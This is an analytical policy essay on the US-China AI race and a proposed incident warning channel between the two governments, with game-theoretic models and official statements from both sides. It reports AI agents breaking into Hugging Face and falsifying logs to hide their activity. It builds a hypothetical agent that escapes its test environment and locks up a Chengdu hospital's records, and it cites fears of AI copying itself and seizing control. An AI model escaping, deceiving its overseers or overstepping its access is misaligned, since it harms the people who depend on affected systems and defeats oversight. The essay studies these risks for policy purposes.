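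Denial has worked less well for models. Chinese open-weight models have come close to American ones despite chip controls. Distillation may be part of the reason, and the controls do little about models that are already public. Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company runs and how large its next model is. They may be worth having for the delay this causes, but they don't make AI safe.

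A lead also does not protect a country from its own accidents. A larger lead over China would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It might make such accidents worse, because the leading country is the first to run each more dangerous system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing means sacrificing some safety for speed, and that the winner could suffer along with everyone else if it lost control of its systems.

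Suppose the risk of a catastrophe cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 points to below the 3 that each side gets when both hold back. Racing is then a mistake if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing may still be better than being the only one to stop. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on Bessent's claim that China will not pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and add that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

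Supporters of racing reasonably answer that the leader is in the best position to make AI systems safe because it has the most powerful ones to study. But the leader has to use that position to work on safety. Amodei would use part of the lead for this, while Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle" the technology's growth.

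## The case for warning channels without limits on development

Some officials want to compete with China as hard as they can and still have someone to call when an AI system goes wrong. They think rivals should warn each other about serious accidents and compare how they test new models, but neither should have to limit what it builds. Of the main views, this is the closest to American policy as officials described it in late 2026.

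Bessent explained the policy in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. He said that Trump had directed the dialogue with Beijing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Straits Times quotes him as saying that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The governments would compare tests and use the alert channel to report serious incidents involving their own models. The plan contains no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, and Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

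The speech is good evidence of what Washington wants but weaker evidence of what Beijing has accepted. China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned AI's risks and benefits but not pre-release testing or human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent first proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This omission fits the policy, since the two countries can run a warning line without agreeing on who may buy which chips.

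### What a warning costs and what it might prevent

A warning gives away very little capability. If an American AI agent escapes and starts attacking a Chinese bank, Washington can warn Beijing without handing over the model's parameters or explaining how its developer trained it. American developers can also keep building at full speed.

An accident that looks like an attack could do far more harm. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, they say, the US and Chinese governments might have only minutes to decide whether one had attacked the other. Automated defences could make things worse. BOL News' *US-China military AI race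 raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, explains why a cyber accident might carry a nuclear risk. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which describes when the country might use nuclear weapons, suggests that the United States could use them in response to some non-nuclear attacks with very severe effects. Al-Sayed thinks these may include cyberattacks.

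It is hard to estimate how much danger a warning line would remove. Neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor the one at Medicare brought two rivals close to conflict. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. But a warning line costs little more than telephones and staff, so it would be worth funding even if it prevented few wars.

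Warnings have drawbacks other than lost capability. A government that sends one admits that a company under its jurisdiction has harmed people abroad, and the company may face lawsuits or lose customers. These consequences fall on the people who would have to give the warning, so it may harm them considerably even if it does little harm to the country.

### A hospital in Chengdu

Kyle Chan gives the example of an AI accident that shuts down a hospital. To extend that example, suppose an American company is training an agent to repair faults in computer networks. On a Friday evening in California, already Saturday morning in China, the agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu and changes the passwords. Doctors can no longer open patient records, and ambulances start taking patients elsewhere. This hypothetical incident shows how much the two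 governments would have to settle before a warning could reach the right person in time.

Someone first has to work out whose agent it is. The hospital's technicians can see that their computers have failed, and perhaps that the traffic comes from rented servers in a third country. The company can learn much more from its own records, if someone is monitoring them on a Friday evening. Even then, the records may be misleading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Al-Sayed adds that some of this year's breaches were discovered only months later. A warning channel between governments cannot shorten this delay, because neither government has anything to report yet.

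Paul Triolo puts a domestic duty to report first because the engineers in California have to tell Washington once they understand what has happened. Al-Sayed describes American regulation as light. The government encourages companies to give it access to their models but does not require it, and some intrusions became known only because the companies chose to report them. Under this system, a company's lawyers might well advise it to finish its own investigation before telling the government.

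A duty to report would need a deadline and an office that takes calls at weekends. A one-hour deadline would be useful to the hospital in Chengdu, but a week would be too late. Companies should also be able to report a suspicion without admitting fault, or they will wait until they are sure. China would need similar rules in case a Chinese agent affects a hospital in Ohio.

American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell Beijing. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule, Washington would call as soon as it knew the agent had entered the hospital's network. Under Chan's narrower test of serious harm, it might wait until the hospital had to turn patients away. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes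 a trigger under which a government would report anything an autonomous system did that the other side could mistake for an attack. It also suggests warnings about rogue AI systems detected anywhere in the world, even if they had harmed neither country.

Each threshold has a drawback. Triolo's would give the earliest warning, but it would cover many trivial intrusions, and officials who receive notices every day may stop reading them carefully. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A rule based on appearances best fits the channel's purpose, but it requires American officials to guess what Chinese officials will think, at a time when neither side knows much.

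Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, but a government is unlikely to warn others about an attack it ordered itself, so the category of deliberate attacks makes most sense for those by criminals or terrorists. Even then, a government may have reasons to stay quiet. If a gang in Texas had used the agent to extort money from the hospital, Washington would have just as much reason to call, but it might hesitate to reveal a police investigation.

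Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. A diplomat could pass on a message but could not say whether the agent was still running or which of the hospital's machines it had reached. A laboratory that tests models would understand these details, but it may have nobody on duty at night and no authority to give companies orders.

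The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, offer a partial model. They are staffed around the clock and exchange short messages in a fixed format, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed points out that governments use these centres to report their own actions, whereas information about an escaped agent would first come from a private company. The AI channel would therefore need a fast connection to each developer as well as one between the capitals.

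The first message would probably have to go out before anyone knew the full story. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, BOL News reports, which officials could use to clarify whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the Chengdu case, Washington might only be able to say honestly in the first hour that the incident was still under investigation. Beijing would still learn that the Americans knew about the problem and, as far as they could tell, had not ordered it. If the agent had instead reached a military or nuclear command system, Sisson would want the message to go quickly to both leaders.

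Officials also have to decide how much to reveal. The hospital's technicians would want to know which accounts the agent was using and how it got in. Identifying the accounts would help them lock it out and is fairly harmless. Explaining how it got in might expose a software flaw that also exists in American hospitals, which China's intelligence services could exploit before anyone fixed it. Beijing would also worry about giving American engineers the records of a Chinese hospital network. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical details, but the governments would still have to agree in advance on which details those are.

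Finally, the two sides need to know what happens after the call. Washington might promise to make the company shut the agent down, and Beijing might promise not to retaliate in the meantime. The governments had announced no such arrangement by 17 November, two days before Trump met Xi, and EconoTimes found nothing in public materials about who would staff the channel or which incidents would count. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, either country could still misread a technical event as an attack.

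Using a warning channel regularly might help with some of this. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact. Officials who have already dealt with a minor intrusion together will know whom to call about an attack on a hospital, which is a reason to set the threshold for warnings low at first, despite the extra messages. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests an even simpler start, in which each government explains how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them.

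### Too little, or only for show

People who want stricter controls can fairly object that the warning call comes after the patients in Chengdu have lost their doctors' records. A warning may prevent a war over an accident, but it does not make the accident less likely. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and a better hotline would do almost nothing about the danger she has in mind.

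Al-Sayed goes further and calls a channel modelled on the nuclear centres pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. She worries that messages between states would draw attention away from the developers responsible for a failure. "Pointless" is too strong, since a company might report an incident voluntarily and Washington could then pass the report on. But she is right that a channel without a duty to report would depend on the goodwill of the companies with the most to lose. She also thinks that having to agree on a standard message would make governments consider technical and organisational questions, which could lead to broader rules at home and abroad.

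Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations will allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, critics who reject the channel as too weak may end up with nothing.

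His estimate may be a little low. On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and AI should not take major military actions by itself. The agreement would restrict how the two countries use AI, but not what they develop. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect it, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. However, VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The two armies could also interpret it differently. Jiang had already asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

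Trump has not been entirely clear about limits. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules, but he also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant only alerts and tests, but if he meant binding limits on new models, he was moving away from the policy Bessent had described nine days earlier.

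Others object that the channel lets two governments look cooperative while they keep fighting over the technology. When Bessent warned in September about losing the race, both governments were preparing to discuss AI safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the November chip restrictions will test a fragile détente. Chinese critics can reasonably ask why they should trust warnings from a government trying to hold back their industry, and American critics can ask why Washington should reveal its accidents to a country whose models it calls dangerous.

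Neither government has hidden the rivalry, though, and Bessent described it in the same speech that promoted the channel. Countries need such a channel more when they distrust each other, and Triolo thinks this one could remain useful when tensions are high. But Beijing may not keep chips and safety as separate as Bessent does. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced, including the chip rules. If Chinese officials refused to staff the line until the United States took such steps, the hospital in Chengdu would not get warnings through it until there was a trade deal.

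## Which threats make an agreement worth having

People who hold these three views often disagree about quantities, such as how likely accidents are, how much a lead is worth and what it would take to check on a rival. A small model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how much each quantity matters. All its numbers are illustrative, so the results are useful only for comparing one kind of threat with another.

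### Two states and two speeds

Two states are developing AI, and each can go Fast or be Careful. A Fast state deploys new systems as soon as it can, while a Careful one tests them properly first. If only one state goes Fast, it gains an advantage worth g and the other loses the same amount. If both go Fast, these gains and losses cancel out.

Going Fast can also cause accidents, such as an agent escaping or a dangerous model reaching criminals. Each Fast state causes an accident with probability p. The accident lowers that state's payoff by D and its rival's by a fraction s of D. The two states can agree to be Careful and check on each other. The checks lower each side's payoff by c and are assumed to work.

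A state that goes Fast gains g if its rival is Careful and avoids losing g if its rival is Fast. In either case, it expects to lose pD through its own accidents. Going Fast is therefore the better choice whenever pD is less than g, whatever the rival does. The rival's accidents do not affect this choice, because the state cannot prevent them by slowing down.

When both go Fast, each expects to lose pD from its own accidents and psD from its rival's, for a total of p(1+s)D. Under a checked agreement, each loses only c, so the agreement is better for both when p(1+s)D is greater than c.

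Suppose g is 10, D is 100, s is 0.8 and c is 3. Going fast is then worthwhile as long as p is below 10%. The agreement is better than both sides going fast once p is above 3/180, or about 1.7%.

| Chance of an accident (p) | What both states do without an agreement | Result for each | Result for each under a checked agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Go Fast | 0 | −3 |
| 1% | Go Fast | −1.8 | −3 |
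| 5% | Go Fast | −9 | −3 |
| 9% | Go Fast | −16.2 | −3 |
| 12% | Stay Careful | 0 | −3 |

At 5% this is the prisoner's dilemma. A state that goes Fast alone expects to gain 5, while its Careful rival expects to lose 14. A promise alone would not hold because either side could gain 5 by breaking it, so the agreement needs checks. At 1% the burden of the checks outweighs the harm from the accidents they would prevent. At 12% being Careful is already in each state's own interest, so neither has a reason to take on the burden of an agreement.

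So more danger strengthens the case for an agreement only up to a point. In this example, an agreement is both needed and worthwhile when p is between about 1.7% and 10%. That range depends on the size of D compared with g. If the harm from an accident, D, were 1,000 instead of 100, the range would run from about 0.17% to 1%. Someone who fears an enormous catastrophe therefore has to explain why governments don't slow down on their own. Governments may think the catastrophe is much less likely, or may want the lead very badly.

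*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the second possibility, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. An official who goes Fast when p is 20% must value the lead at more than 20, a fifth of the loss from an accident. Valuing the lead this highly makes an agreement useful over a wider range of p, but also more tempting to break.

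Cross-border harm matters less than those who emphasize it suggest. Even if accidents hurt only the country that caused them (s = 0), an agreement would be worth having when p was between 3% and 10%. Each state would be running risks at home solely to avoid falling behind, and an agreement would let both stop.

### A weapon that works as intended

In this game, p is zero for a government that fears only deliberate attack, because it expects its rival's systems to do exactly what their operators want. Both states go Fast, neither gets ahead, and an agreement would leave each 3 worse off. An agreement is worthwhile only if it spares each state more than 3 in losses from racing that the game has so far ignored, which might include money spent purely on keeping up or a higher risk of war.

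In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it came. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal Operations Research, makes the same point in game-theory terms. Military preparations and even war are not zero-sum, so potential enemies can both gain from restraint.

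Fear of a weapon can therefore justify an agreement, but an agreement on AI may save little money. Companies build data centres largely for commercial reasons and would build many of them even without a foreign rival. Reducing the risk of war is the better reason for an agreement, particularly if each government is considering sabotaging the other's projects.

The leader also has less reason to sign than the laggard. Suppose the leader expects to finish 4 ahead if both race, the laggard expects to finish 4 behind, and each would lose 3 under an agreement. The leader would accept only if the agreement saved it more than 7 in racing costs, because it would give up a gain of 4 and also lose 3. The laggard would accept even if the agreement saved it nothing, because losing 3 is better than losing 4.

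Some models yield a pessimistic result because they treat AI entirely as a weapon. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures each country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, so in the model both countries cut safety work to the minimum. But the measure leaves out the harm from an accident, which effectively sets p to zero, so the countries had no reason to be careful in the first place.

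Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, begins with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once he includes cumulative shared risks, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intended.

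### A warning after an accident

Warnings need a separate calculation because the accident has already happened. Suppose a warning causes the sender a loss of 0.5 through embarrassment and legal trouble, but prevents retaliation that would cause a loss of 20. If there is a 10% chance that the victim will mistake the accident for an attack, the warning prevents an average loss of 2 and leaves the sender 1.5 better off. If the chance is only 1%, the warning prevents an average loss of 0.2 and leaves the sender 0.3 worse off, so the sender stays silent.

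The break-even point is 2.5%, assuming the other government receives and believes the warning. This figure doesn't depend on the value of a lead or the cost of checking an agreement. A government that refuses every limit on its own speed can still want a warning line, which supports the policy Bessent described in November.

At 1%, staying silent may still hurt both countries over time. The victim of a minor accident probably won't retaliate, but it could repair the damage faster if someone told it what had happened. Suppose this help is worth 2. If each country expects to be the victim about as often as the culprit, both gain by promising in advance to report serious accidents, even those that nobody is likely to mistake for attacks. A line that relies on self-interest alone would miss these cases.

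It is hard to say whether the real chance of misattribution is nearer 10% or 1%. Schelling (1960) had the same trouble estimating the chance of accidental nuclear war, and noted that novelists had published more explicit accounts than analysts had of how one might start.

### The security dilemma

Steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, so a state that arms out of fear may frighten its neighbours into arming too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, asked when the dilemma is mild enough for rivals to cooperate, and several of his answers correspond to terms in the game.

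He found that cooperation is more likely when a state gains little by exploiting others and loses little when others exploit it. Here, g stands for both amounts. Cooperation is also more likely when mutual restraint is worth a lot and mutual hostility does a lot of harm, which corresponds to the comparison between c and p(1+s)D.

Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when defence had the advantage over attack. The Treasury's work with banks shows how a country might bring that about. If better-protected software cut the value of a lead from 10 to 4, each state would choose to be Careful on its own once p passed 4%. So stronger defences at home, which supporters of racing recommend, also weaken the reason to race.

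He also thought cooperation was easier when states could tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones, but this condition is harder to meet with AI. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A rival that sees the model improve cannot tell which use its owner intends.

### How much risk rivals choose to run

States in this game can choose between only two speeds, but real developers can cut any number of tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competing teams that each choose their own level of precaution. Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. How badly a team wants to avoid losing depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of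 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

In one case, two teams have the highest level of enmity, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If skill and precautions can change the score by equal amounts, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 80%. These percentages don't estimate the risk from real AI, but they show why hostility and extra competitors are dangerous even when nobody wants a disaster.

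In the same example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when the two teams learn how skilled they are. A team has a stronger reason to cut corners if it knows that it has a close rival or that its own skill is low. This would complicate any agreement that required states to reveal their progress.

Safety improvements can also backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if rivals are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may lead the rivals to use them. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the benefit. In an extreme case in the two-speed game, better safety methods cut p from 11% to 9%, both states switch from Careful to Fast, and each goes from losing nothing to losing 16.2.

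The game exaggerates the effect because it leaves out benefits of speed that both countries might share, such as new medicines. Once both countries are going Fast, further safety gains help. Cutting the risk from 9% to 2% would reduce each side's expected loss from 16.2 to 3.6.

### When states need reassurance

The upper limit of 10% assumes that a state can avoid its own share of the danger by slowing down, whatever its rival does. That is reasonable for escaped agents, since each country's agents can escape separately, but less so for superintelligence. If the first country to build it decides everyone's fate, a country that slows down alone may lose the race and still suffer the disaster.

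Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma". Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather cooperate if it were sure the other would too, but might race for fear that the other will.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each situation arises. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both race if the catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does.

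These thresholds fall if losing the race matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the winner's advantage is 70% of its maximum. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The campaign gives readers a reason to question the 15% figure, which comes from surveys of researchers, but no reason to question the algebra.

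*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents another RAND model, in which countries may still accelerate when they think the dangers outweigh the advantage of being first, but cooperation becomes more stable. An agreement could therefore be useful well above the 10% limit in the two-speed game. Its purpose there would be different: to reassure each government that the other would also rather hold back.

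### What the game leaves out

This game's most important omission is that real governments can watch each other and respond over time, whereas its states choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

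If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, pacing (advancing only as fast as safety allows) is stable and permanent racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing. That small difference is enough to keep both racing. If both start out pacing, the threat that one breach will start a permanent race can keep them pacing.

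That threat is weaker if a company can build a better model in secret. The longer its rival takes to find out, the larger the lead the company gains by cheating, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Alex Stamos worries about models that Chinese developers have not shown anyone. Such models would therefore be a problem for an agreement as well as a security threat.

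Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about progress and faster safety research both help, which seems to contradict the warnings about information and risk compensation. In their model, companies can respond to a cheat, whereas in "Racing to the Precipice" a team that learns about its rivals can only adjust its own precautions. Faster safety research also lets companies that pace themselves to it move faster, so they give up less by holding back. But if safety has fallen far enough behind by the time an agreement is proposed, the leader prefers to keep racing.

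*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would improve the chances of winning for the first party to cheat. By that standard, even an accurate inspection may be worth very little if it comes a year late.

The two states in the game are also equals. "Safety Not Guaranteed" suggests that the most reckless competitor may be a hostile laggard that is fairly close behind, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. It may become more careful if it catches up, and a weaker laggard may not try to win at all. This is a problem for Washington's chip controls, which could keep China fairly close behind if David Sacks is right that the gap is six to nine months.

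States may still be able to reach an agreement when one is technologically ahead of the other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

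Companies make many of the choices that the game gives to states. Suppose a company would receive half the gain from going Fast (5) but bear only a fifth of the damage at home (20). It would go Fast whenever p was below 25%. When p is between 10% and 25%, its government would want it to slow down regardless of what the rival country did. The government could achieve this without a treaty by regulating the company, so "the Chinese won't pause" is a poor reason not to regulate.

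Finally, both states in the game agree about p. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, and two governments could disagree as widely as those readers might. Suppose one government thinks p is 1% and the other thinks it is 8%. The first expects to lose 1.8 in a race and 3 under the agreement, so it refuses. The second expects to lose 14.4 in a race, so it could offer the first something worth a little more than 1.2, perhaps chips or a trade concession, and both would consider themselves better off.

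If the worried government put p at 12% instead, it would be Careful with or without a deal. Its rival, still believing 1%, would expect to gain 9 by going Fast alone and would want more than 12 to give that up. The worried government might still pay, since it expects to lose 19.6 without a deal. But it would pay about ten times as much because its rival knew it would be Careful anyway, which gives a worried government a reason to hide its fear.

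## Whether Washington and Beijing fear the same things

Public statements are an imperfect guide to what officials fear, because a government that admits it is afraid of AI accidents may have to concede more to get its rival's cooperation. Anonymous briefings are imperfect too, because outsiders cannot check them. Even so, the record is fairly clear that Washington and Beijing both worry about AI agents that escape control and about criminals with capable models, though neither seems to put these worries first.

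### China's public warnings

The most detailed Chinese statement comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who oversees the country's intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September 2026, eleven days before Xi was due in Washington, he published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*, a report from a Hong Kong news site, gives his six risks in order:

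1. "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up division.
2. AI is transforming cyberattacks. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks in this change.
3. Spying and leaks are growing, partly because careless Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. Leading countries invoke national security to justify blacklists, technology controls and closed-source systems that hold others back.
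5. Laws and ethical rules cannot keep up with the technology.
6. AI is becoming central to warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen neither accused anyone of using either American model against China nor discussed China's own hacking. Chen was worried about what the models could do, and the British test results for Mythos gave him good reason to be.

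The fourth risk that China's intelligence chief lists is American policy, including the chip controls that people who want the United States to stay ahead see as a defence. He does not want China to slow down either. In Cowhig's translation (2026), he calls AI a "strategic technology" and says that innovation must be the driving force, with security as the "baseline requirement".

Loss of control is not among the six risks. But the day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework and named loss of control as a core risk. Chinese regulators had been writing about the possibility for two years, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. In the September 2024 framework, they said they could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In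 September 2025 they added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked this principle to threats to human survival.

The frameworks are non-binding guidance. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more practical guidelines for AI agents, asking developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. These guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside ordinary problems such as software vulnerabilities and corrupted training data. In Chinese documents, "loss of control" can therefore refer to anything from a misbehaving program to a threat to humanity. Two governments that promised to report a "loss of control" could have very different events in mind.

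At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to a translated passage in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He also praised openness. Bloomberg's article *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, published in The Business Times, adds that he opposed stretching the concept of national security, which was also one of Chen's complaints.

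The Center for American Progress guessed that the Communist Party fears a rogue AI system because the resulting chaos could threaten its hold on power. The official texts support only part of this guess. Chinese regulators take runaway AI seriously, but Chen thought the threat to the party came from people who use AI for propaganda.

### Reports from unnamed sources

In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing feared someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China. They also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access to its models for normal purposes. The report, which The Business Times published as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, relies on unnamed sources.

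A country can fear a model and still want to use it, because without access it has to face attacks that use the model without the model's help in repairing its own software. In 2025, well before Mythos appeared, Anthropic blocked its services to Chinese-controlled companies, citing American national security. In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign entity, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both.

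Chen's article, published about a month after the Bloomberg report, confirmed the fear of Mythos as a weapon. There is less public evidence that Beijing resents its lack of access, although Chen's objection to closed-source systems comes close to expressing this. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, gave another reason for suspicion, telling Bloomberg on the record that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military.

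The unnamed sources also said that Beijing was preparing responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Beijing might sanction American developers or add them to a restricted list. Neither step would do much immediate harm to Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

Some Chinese companies treated Mythos as a business opportunity. Ten days after Anthropic announced the model in April, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) reported that people in the industry were comparing it to a nuclear weapon, and predicted that Chinese security companies with their own models would benefit. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that one such company, 360 Security Technology, unveiled two models in late June and presented them as counterparts to Mythos.

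According to a second leak, which Reuters reported on 7 July, Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Zafar's second-hand account of the report says that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance, and had discussed using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. If so, they wanted at least partly to stop foreigners from copying Chinese models, which is what Washington accuses China of doing to American ones. The reported plan had not stopped open releases by late July, when Moonshot AI was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published them.

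### Washington's complaints about Chinese models

American officials' most formal complaint has been about distillation. In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, President Trump's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He said they hid behind proxy accounts and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

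Kratsios worried about business and security. Copied models might appear to perform about as well as American ones at a fraction of the cost. The copiers could also "deliberate[ly] strip security protocols" from them, according to the passage quoted by ASIS International. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information and coordinating defences, and that the day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on the companies responsible.

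By September the accusations were more specific. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as well as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They alleged, for instance, that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

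There is fairly good evidence of large-scale distillation, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the House committee that they had detected it coming from China. It is harder to know how much of the Chinese labs' progress it explains. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the accused companies, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. At least one of the agencies' claims also cannot be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August.

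On security, the agencies argue that better Chinese models could improve military and cyberattack capabilities that China might use against the United States and its allies, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. Here they share Bessent's fear that the United States will lose its lead.

American government tests show that American models still have a substantial lead over Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and warned that their censorship might also pose a risk to national security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the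 American frontier. By then DeepSeek had improved on price, and its model was more cost-efficient than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

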